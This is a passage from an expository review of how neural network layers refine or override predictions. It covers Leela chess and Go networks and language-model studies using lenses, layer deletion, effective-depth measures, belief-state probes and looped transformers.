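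Random directions of the same length helped far less, so the improvement doesn't come from just disturbing the network. But this doesn't show that the edit restores an abandoned solution, because the edited network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often captures, checks and sacrifices, so pushing any network towards such moves could solve more puzzles, even where it had calculated nothing.

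Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection. For each of 31 evaluation terms, they measured how well it distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Terms that distinguished these moves better also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety terms still worked better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. Caution therefore seems to be part of the cause, as well as the type of move. The steered network might still not play better chess, since most positions in a game contain no winning sacrifice.

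At the forgotten positions, the value head estimates the player's chance of winning at 21.6% on average. After the solution's first move, the estimate rises to 75.6%. The network can thus recognise the win one move later, but neither head finds it reliably in the puzzle position. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low first estimate to the policy. Averaging the value head's estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The value head is in effect predicting the result of the moves the network is likely to play.

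### The training target

Training probably didn't teach the network to avoid these moves. Leela's policy head learns from a tree search, which tries continuations, evaluates the resulting positions with the value head, and returns most often to promising moves. The training target for each move is its share of visits. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

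If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have been the solution. The team thinks they probably never did, and suggests that the network carries over cautious play that usually helps in training games. This helps explain why the last layer adds 598 rating points averaged over whole games but does harm on a minority of positions. The final block of Jastrzębski and colleagues' image classifier also helped on some images and hurt on others, but it raised the overall loss on test images.

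The override also costs time when Leela plays with its search. For each move, the search adds a bonus to the average value found so far:

bonus(m) = c · p(m) · √(all visits) / (1 + visits to m)

The bonus for a move is proportional to the policy's probability p(m). In the Qxf1+ example, p(m) falls from 30.6% at layer 13 to 5.8% at the output, which cuts the bonus to about a fifth for the same visit counts. With enough search, the program still solves forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would with layer 13's probabilities. On puzzles that the full network solves, the final layer's probabilities guide the search better.

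### Could the lens create the effect?

A reading from an intermediate layer is the output of Leela with its later layers deleted, a network that nobody trained. If the reading is partly noise, some layers will pick the right move by chance. If each of the 14 intermediate layers had an independent 5% chance of ranking the solution first in a puzzle the full network fails, about half of the failures would count as forgotten (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering results imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures, or 39%, were forgotten.

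Neighbouring layers are not independent, so chance would probably produce fewer forgotten puzzles than this calculation suggests. But the calculation shows that the number of forgotten puzzles is weak evidence on its own. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different widths, depths and training generations, but this is weak evidence on its own too, because some puzzles will fall into this group whenever the layers disagree and each makes some mistakes. The selection also affects comparisons between layers. By the policy's training loss, layer 13 was closer to the target than the output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but the output fails on all of these puzzles by definition.

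Other results make it unlikely that the lens is the whole explanation. When the team kept the learned shifts they normally drop, the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and nearly the same puzzles counted as forgotten. The lens has no trained parameters, so it can't have learned to solve puzzles. A tuned lens would be a poor check because it is trained to agree with the final output, which could hide the disagreement being tested. Cutting one attention entry also removed the solution from layer 13 much more often than cutting the controls did, which would be unlikely if the readings were noise.

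The steering test uses the lens only to choose which puzzles count as forgotten, since the researchers judge success by the full network's move. They also traced the effect of an edit at layer 2 on the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. This supports the idea that early steering mostly weakens a late override instead of producing a better solution earlier.

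The lens probably exaggerates how many solutions the network finds and then abandons, particularly where the solution ranks first only in early layers. In the puzzles where layer 13's choice depends on look-ahead, however, the final layer does seem to override the result of a calculation. The tests cannot show how much of this comes from Leela's unusual design, because all the causal experiments use a single network that normalises after each addition, and there is no Leela network with the more common arrangement for comparison.

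### An early judgement and a late policy in Go

Leela Zero, a different kind of network, helps a little with that question. It is an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero that plays Go using 40 convolutional residual blocks. It applies a ReLU after each addition but does not normalise the running total. Its vectors are 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers matching the board.

A 2023 analysis applied the policy head of Leela Zero, a Go network, after every block. On two example boards, the best moves stood out after about 10 blocks, but over 50 boards from real games, the probabilities were not close to the final ones until after block 30. Late convergence is therefore not specific to Leela Chess Zero's normalisation or to chess. The comparison is loose, because the analysis measured only how far each layer's probabilities were from the final ones, not how well each layer plays.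 That distance also depends on how confident the layer is.

The same work traced one tactical judgement, about ladders, through the network. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the defender extends the group to escape, so the stones run diagonally across the board. At the edge, the group can no longer escape. If one of the defender's stones lies on the path, the group can connect to it and escape, so continuing the ladder is a mistake for the attacker. On 50 pairs of boards that differed only in such a stone, Leela Zero gave the continuing move a typical probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it.

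To find where the network computes this, the researcher copied activations from the run with the stone into the run without it. Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log-probability, while the next most important channel reproduced 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points across the board per block, and in one example it needed at least four blocks to get from the stone to the move it affects. The channel responded by about the fourth block, which is practically as early as possible.

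A few early blocks compute a feature, and many later ones use it to change the score of the move, rather than gradually improving a rough first judgement. Some late blocks counteract the others and make the network less confident in the ladder when no stone is in the way. Channel 118 apparently marks stones along a diagonal, leaving other parts of the network to establish whether there is a ladder for those stones to break. When the researcher moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same.

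## Gradual refinement in language models

A language model has no equivalent of the Othello board, which gives researchers 64 intermediate facts to check, so they have inferred what its layers do from less direct evidence. They have arrived at three descriptions. In the first, each layer improves a single prediction of the next token. In the second, the layers form stages with different jobs, and a prediction appears only after earlier stages have built the features it needs. In the third, the late layers add very little.

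The experiments behind these descriptions measure different things, so their results can differ. Lenses and probes measure what researchers can read from a layer, edits to activations measure what the model uses, and deletions measure what the model can do without. For example, if two layers add the same fact to the residual stream, the model may use both copies and still perform just as well when one of the layers is deleted.

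### How feed-forward layers promote tokens

The best-known mechanism for steady refinement is in the feed-forward layers. Apart from a constant, a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = Σ a(j) v(j)

Here a(j) is the activity of neuron j, which depends on the input, and v(j) is a fixed vector. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the unembedding U turns this into

U MLP(h) = Σ a(j) U v(j)

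Each neuron therefore has a fixed list of token scores, U v(j), and adds it to the prediction in proportion to its activity. Suppose a neuron's list has 2 for "breakfast", 1.5 for "lunch" and about 0 for everything else. At an activity of 0.5, the neuron raises the score of "breakfast" by 1 and that of "lunch" by 0.75. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that predictions form in this way, as successive layers promote groups of related tokens.

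These lists show the result of applying the unembedding directly to a neuron's output. The neuron may not affect the prediction this way, because a later layer may cancel v(j) or use it as input to another computation.

Layers do not all refine the prediction equally, because neurons that strongly promote a few tokens occur mainly in the second half of the network. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that these neurons appeared around the middle of the network in 11 models and were most common about 85% of the way through. In the final layers, neurons that strongly suppress a few tokens outnumbered them.

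Lad and colleagues also trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, which they take as a sign that the model combines the neurons' contributions to the prediction. This is weak evidence, because a probe with more inputs usually does better whether or not the model combines those inputs as the probe does.

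Under the logit lens, a model's prediction often appears to improve from layer to layer. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents and a question that one of them answered. The correct answer usually became the top token in the middle or late layers. The model then took more layers to settle on it when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or end. The logit lens measures what can be read from each layer, so the extra layers could be refining the answer or doing something else that disturbs the reading.

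### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also altered four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of text without retraining them.

Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left the models with 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions and spread the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them.

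Like the deletions in image classifiers, these results fit several accounts. The swaps also show that a middle layer seldom depends heavily on the layer just before it. If layer 10 computed a new feature from the output of layer 9, swapping them would deprive layer 10 of its input. But if layer 10 needs the output of layer 6, swapping 9 and 10 does no harm, so a model could still compute features in several steps if the steps were a few layers apart.

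The averages can also hide specialised layers. If deleting a layer leaves 95% of predictions unchanged, the other 5% could be for the tokens where that layer matters most.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined these results with lens readings and earlier research into a hypothesis of four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
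| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output; early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens | What the model can do without |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve quickly, and edits are most effective here, while the logit lens barely improves | What is readable and what the model uses |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote tokens appear; the logit lens approaches the final prediction | What is readable |
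| Residual sharpening | Remove outdated features and adjust confidence | Suppressing neurons dominate; the feed-forward outputs are largest | What is readable |

In some Pythia models, the last layers spread probability more widely instead of concentrating it, so "sharpening" isn't always accurate. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers reduce overconfidence. They also say that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of tokens may depart from the average pattern.

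The stages are compatible with refinement. Lad and colleagues describe the second stage as building features iteratively, much as Greff and colleagues proposed for the blocks within a stage of an image classifier. But the hypothesis rules out a next-token prediction that improves at the same rate from the first layer to the last.

The evidence against such steady improvement comes largely from the logit lens, which can miss a prediction in another format. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first at 20% to 33% of positions. The logit lens did so at about 1% of positions in roughly the first fifth of the layers. In the long middle part, the tuned lens reached about 56%,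 while the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%. The logit lens rose to between 30% and 50% only in the last fifth. Much of the sudden progress that the logit lens shows in late layers is therefore a change of format, and the readable information improves more steadily.

After the word "United", a lens can learn to output "States" from the current token alone, so the high score after one layer doesn't mean the model has already started to predict.

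Lombardo and colleagues also found three phases in the lenses themselves. They subtracted the identity from each lens's matrix, found the directions in which the remaining correction was strongest, and measured how similar these directions were between neighbouring layers. On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. In deeper models, most of the additional layers belonged to the middle phase, where the correct candidate gradually overtakes the others. They concluded that extra depth mainly helps a model choose between candidates.

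Their method limits that conclusion. It places exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases, although the measured curves do have the expected shape. The correction is also largest where a layer's format differs most from the output's. Information already in the output format needs no correction, so the measurement misses it. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions, so the phases describe the information a lens can read, without showing whether the model uses it.

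### Late layers that hardly affect one another

The main evidence that late layers add little comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They tested models on mathematics because it should require combining intermediate results. In earlier work they cite, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but hurt performance on mathematics.

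Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten school-level word problems. They first measured the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the residual stream. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine between the output and the stream was mostly negative before the middle, as if the layers were erasing earlier content, and positive after it, as if they were strengthening what was there. The cosine doesn't detect new features at right angles to the stream, so it can't show that the late layers compute nothing new.

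Next, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

change in layer l = ‖F(l) − F′(l)‖ / ‖F(l)‖

F(l) is the layer's normal output and F′(l) is its output after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed many later outputs. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all positions and problems, so a dependence at only a few tokens should still have shown up.

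The deletion experiments on image classifiers lacked this measurement, which shows that late layers mostly do not make up for a skipped one. Csordás and colleagues say the second half refines the predicted probabilities, but the result looks more like many small contributions made in parallel, as in the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues.

In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network made almost no difference, except for a few layers near the top. Later tokens therefore use intermediate results from the first half, while the second half works mostly on the current token. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final prediction at the same depth.

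They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. For this they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later positions:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Effects of 1, 2 and 1 in layers 1, 2 and 3 give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 1 and 2 give 2.25. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems or with the number of steps in factual questions, such as where a book's author was born. Each level had only 20 examples, and a difficulty rating doesn't directly measure how many successive steps a problem needs.

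Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a model with 14 billion parameters from those of a related model with 1.5 billion. Vectors at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. But this pattern shows only where the match is best, not how much of the large model it explains. The large model could compute many extra features and still produce the pattern if the features both models share appeared in the same order. Csordás and colleagues also compared only one pair of models.

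Their own data give two reasons for caution. Across 132 models, greater depth predicted better performance even after they accounted for width. And one model they tested, Qwen 3 32B, used all its layers. Its early layers worked fairly independently of one another, and later layers, starting around layer 40, combined their results.

### When small updates follow from addition

A late layer may change the stream only slightly because the prediction is nearly finished, but each layer's relative effect can also shrink because the stream gets longer as layers add vectors to it. If 64 layers each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, the total has length √64 = 8, so the next vector of length 1 is only an eighth as long as the stream. If all the vectors pointed in the same direction, the next one would be a 64th as long.

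In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue that this growth wastes the capacity of late layers. Most language models normalise the input to each layer, which removes information about the stream's length, so a layer cannot adjust its output to match. A layer could learn to produce longer outputs on average, but this needs larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They built a network that rescales every layer's output in proportion to the stream's length and removes the part that points along the stream. It outperformed ordinary transformers, with larger gains in deeper networks.

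That result suggests that good prediction doesn't require weak late layers, but it shows what a different architecture can achieve, not what existing models use their late layers for. Growth of the stream also can't fully explain the findings of Csordás and colleagues, since it should shrink the relative updates gradually instead of causing a sharp drop and a change of sign in the middle.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how easily a measure of depth can mislead. They calculate ρ(k), the average similarity between the representations of layers that are k apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network with L layers, the effective depth is

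D = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)]

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. If all the layers hold the same representation, D is 1. If they have nothing in common, D is L. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D was between 1.15 and 2.30, which seems to say that the models use about two layers.

It says nothing of the kind. Suppose every layer adds completely new information of the same size. The total after layer 10 still makes up half of the total after layer 20, and in general the similarity between layers l and m is l/m. For each m, adding l/m over all earlier layers gives (m − 1)/2, and adding this over all layers gives L(L − 1)/4. The sum in the formula is this total divided by L, or (L − 1)/4, so

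D = L / [1 + (L − 1)/2] = 2L / (L + 1)

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and can never reach 2. A model in which no layer repeats any other's work would thus also have an effective depth below 2.

The difference between D and this reference is what is informative. In 15 of 16 models, D was 20% to 44% below the reference. Gahtan and colleagues traced most of this gap to similarity between the layers' updates, which is consistent with both refinement and redundancy. D compares only how layers represent the same texts, so it does not measure which layers the model uses or could do without.

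### Harder problems in a controlled test

The dispute over whether harder problems need more depth depends on how researchers define difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used short family stories in which they could set the number of steps exactly. In a two-step story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The longest stories for the pretrained models had ten steps. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one pass through its layers.

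With the logit lens, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through all the models. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to appear at the same layer regardless of story length. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, it appeared several layers earlier for short stories. This is some evidence that larger models use more depth for harder problems, but the logit lens detects only what is readable, and a longer story could make the same answer harder to read.

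Curth and colleagues therefore also tested what the models use. They changed one relationship in a story so that the model gave a different answer, then copied a single vector from the original run into the altered one. Let s be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. The share of the original prediction that copying restores is

recovery = (s after copying − s altered) / (s original − s altered)

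If s is 3 in the original run, −1 in the altered run and 2 after copying, the recovery is 3/4. Copying the vector of the changed word restores the answer only at layers where the rest of the network still gets the information from that word, while copying the vector at the end of the sentence restores it only at layers where the information has already arrived there. The layers in between move information between words.

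In longer stories, information generally left the changed word in earlier layers. The models thus spent more layers combining relationships by starting sooner, not by continuing into later layers. On average, the information also reached the end of the sentence sooner, but not in a second set of stories with more varied relationships.

When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, correct answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, most clearly in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the answers appeared at about the same layer for all lengths, although patching showed that the models still used more layers to combine information from longer stories. The fully fine-tuned models did worse on stories longer than those in training and lost their general language ability, while the others kept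 their accuracy and language ability. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models may have had no layers left for additional steps.

These experiments qualify the conclusion of Csordás and colleagues. Transformers can learn to use more depth for harder problems, and some pretrained models do so to a limited extent. Having to predict all kinds of text may keep pretrained models from reserving more layers for one kind of reasoning.

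### Better predictions inside the model than at its output

If every layer improved the prediction, no intermediate layer should contain a better prediction than the model's output. Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), using sequences for which they could calculate the best possible prediction. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the current state. The best predictor tracks the probability of each state given the letters so far. This set of probabilities is called the belief state.

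Suppose state A emits the letter F 90% of the time, state B emits it 20% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After an F, the probability of A rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. If the state stays the same, the next letter is F with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77. In most of the processes Balcells and colleagues chose, the belief state contains more information than the next-letter probabilities.

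They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states well from early-to-middle layers onwards, and the probe at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of their variation. The models also used this information. Editing the belief state in the last third of the layers moved the output towards the prediction implied by the new belief, while inserting a random one did not. After edits in earlier layers, the original prediction often returned, much as Othello-GPT restored the colour of an edited disc. The cause is uncertain in both cases.

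Balcells and colleagues then trained a lens at each layer to predict the true probabilities of the next letter. For most combinations of model and process, the lenses predicted these probabilities more accurately than the model's own output did, so the model's layers contained the information for a better prediction than the model gave.

The comparison doesn't establish that the late layers move away from a nearly optimal prediction. Balcells and colleagues trained their lenses on the true probabilities, not on the model's output, so a lens might beat the output even at the last layer. The belief probes stayed accurate in later layers, so those layers still contained the information. Any loss in prediction quality may come from how the model turns the belief state into token scores.

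Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a clearer case of late layers making answers worse. They gave models worked examples, with either correct or wrong answers, followed by a new question. The predictions from early layers were similar in both cases. At a certain depth they diverged, and accuracy then fell from layer to layer when the examples were wrong. They traced part of this effect to attention heads in late layers that copy the wrong answers from the prompt, and removing those heads reduced it.

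This resembles how Leela's last layers override winning moves, but the late layers of a language model may be doing what training rewards. If a text has given several wrong answers in a row, the next answer is likely to be wrong too. A layer that copies this pattern then lowers the loss, so it counts as refining the prediction under Jastrzębski and colleagues' definition, even though it moves the prediction away from the truth.

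The format of the prompt can also cause a late fall in accuracy. In Curth and colleagues' ten-step stories, the correct relationship was the top token up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% of the time at the output. The final prediction was often a blank like those on a worksheet. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on.

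### Transformers that repeat their layers

Some transformers apply the same layers several times, so F in the residual equation is the same at each step. Their designers hope this lets the model compute for longer before it produces a token. Each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input, so the passes have to represent information in the same way, which refinement also requires.

Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, a model that repeats its layers. Both had 244 million parameters and were trained from scratch on arithmetic. To see how deep into its layers each model used a token, they replaced that token's vector at one layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. MoEUT used information from the problem in later layers than the ordinary transformer did, and that depth varied more from problem to problem. This test measures what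 the model uses, but the results cover only four problems, which the researchers judged by eye.

On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the results depended on the training target:

| Training target | Ordinary transformer | MoEUT |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 41% | 36% |
| Answer only | 48% | 63% |

Repeating layers therefore helped only when the model did not also have to predict the questions. Ordinary transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so separate layers alone do not explain why pretrained language models use a fixed depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that if the training target causes this, repeating layers will not change it.

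Repeating a computation is also different from refining an estimate. Suppose a model computes 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 with one multiplication per pass, producing 12, 60 and then 120. The 12 is a correct intermediate result, not a rough estimate of 120. A model that started at 100 and moved to 115 and then 120 would be refining its answer. Both models could use the same weights at every pass and give the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which process a model used. To find out, researchers would have to track the errors on individual problems from pass to pass, edit an intermediate value to see whether later passes correct it, and check whether additional passes leave a correct answer unchanged.

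Even if a repeated-layer model passed these tests, it would show only that refinement can work. An ordinary language model has separate weights for each layer and is trained to run the layers once, in a fixed order. Nothing requires layer 20 to be able to process the output of layer 30, and the swapping experiments test only whether adjacent layers can be swapped.
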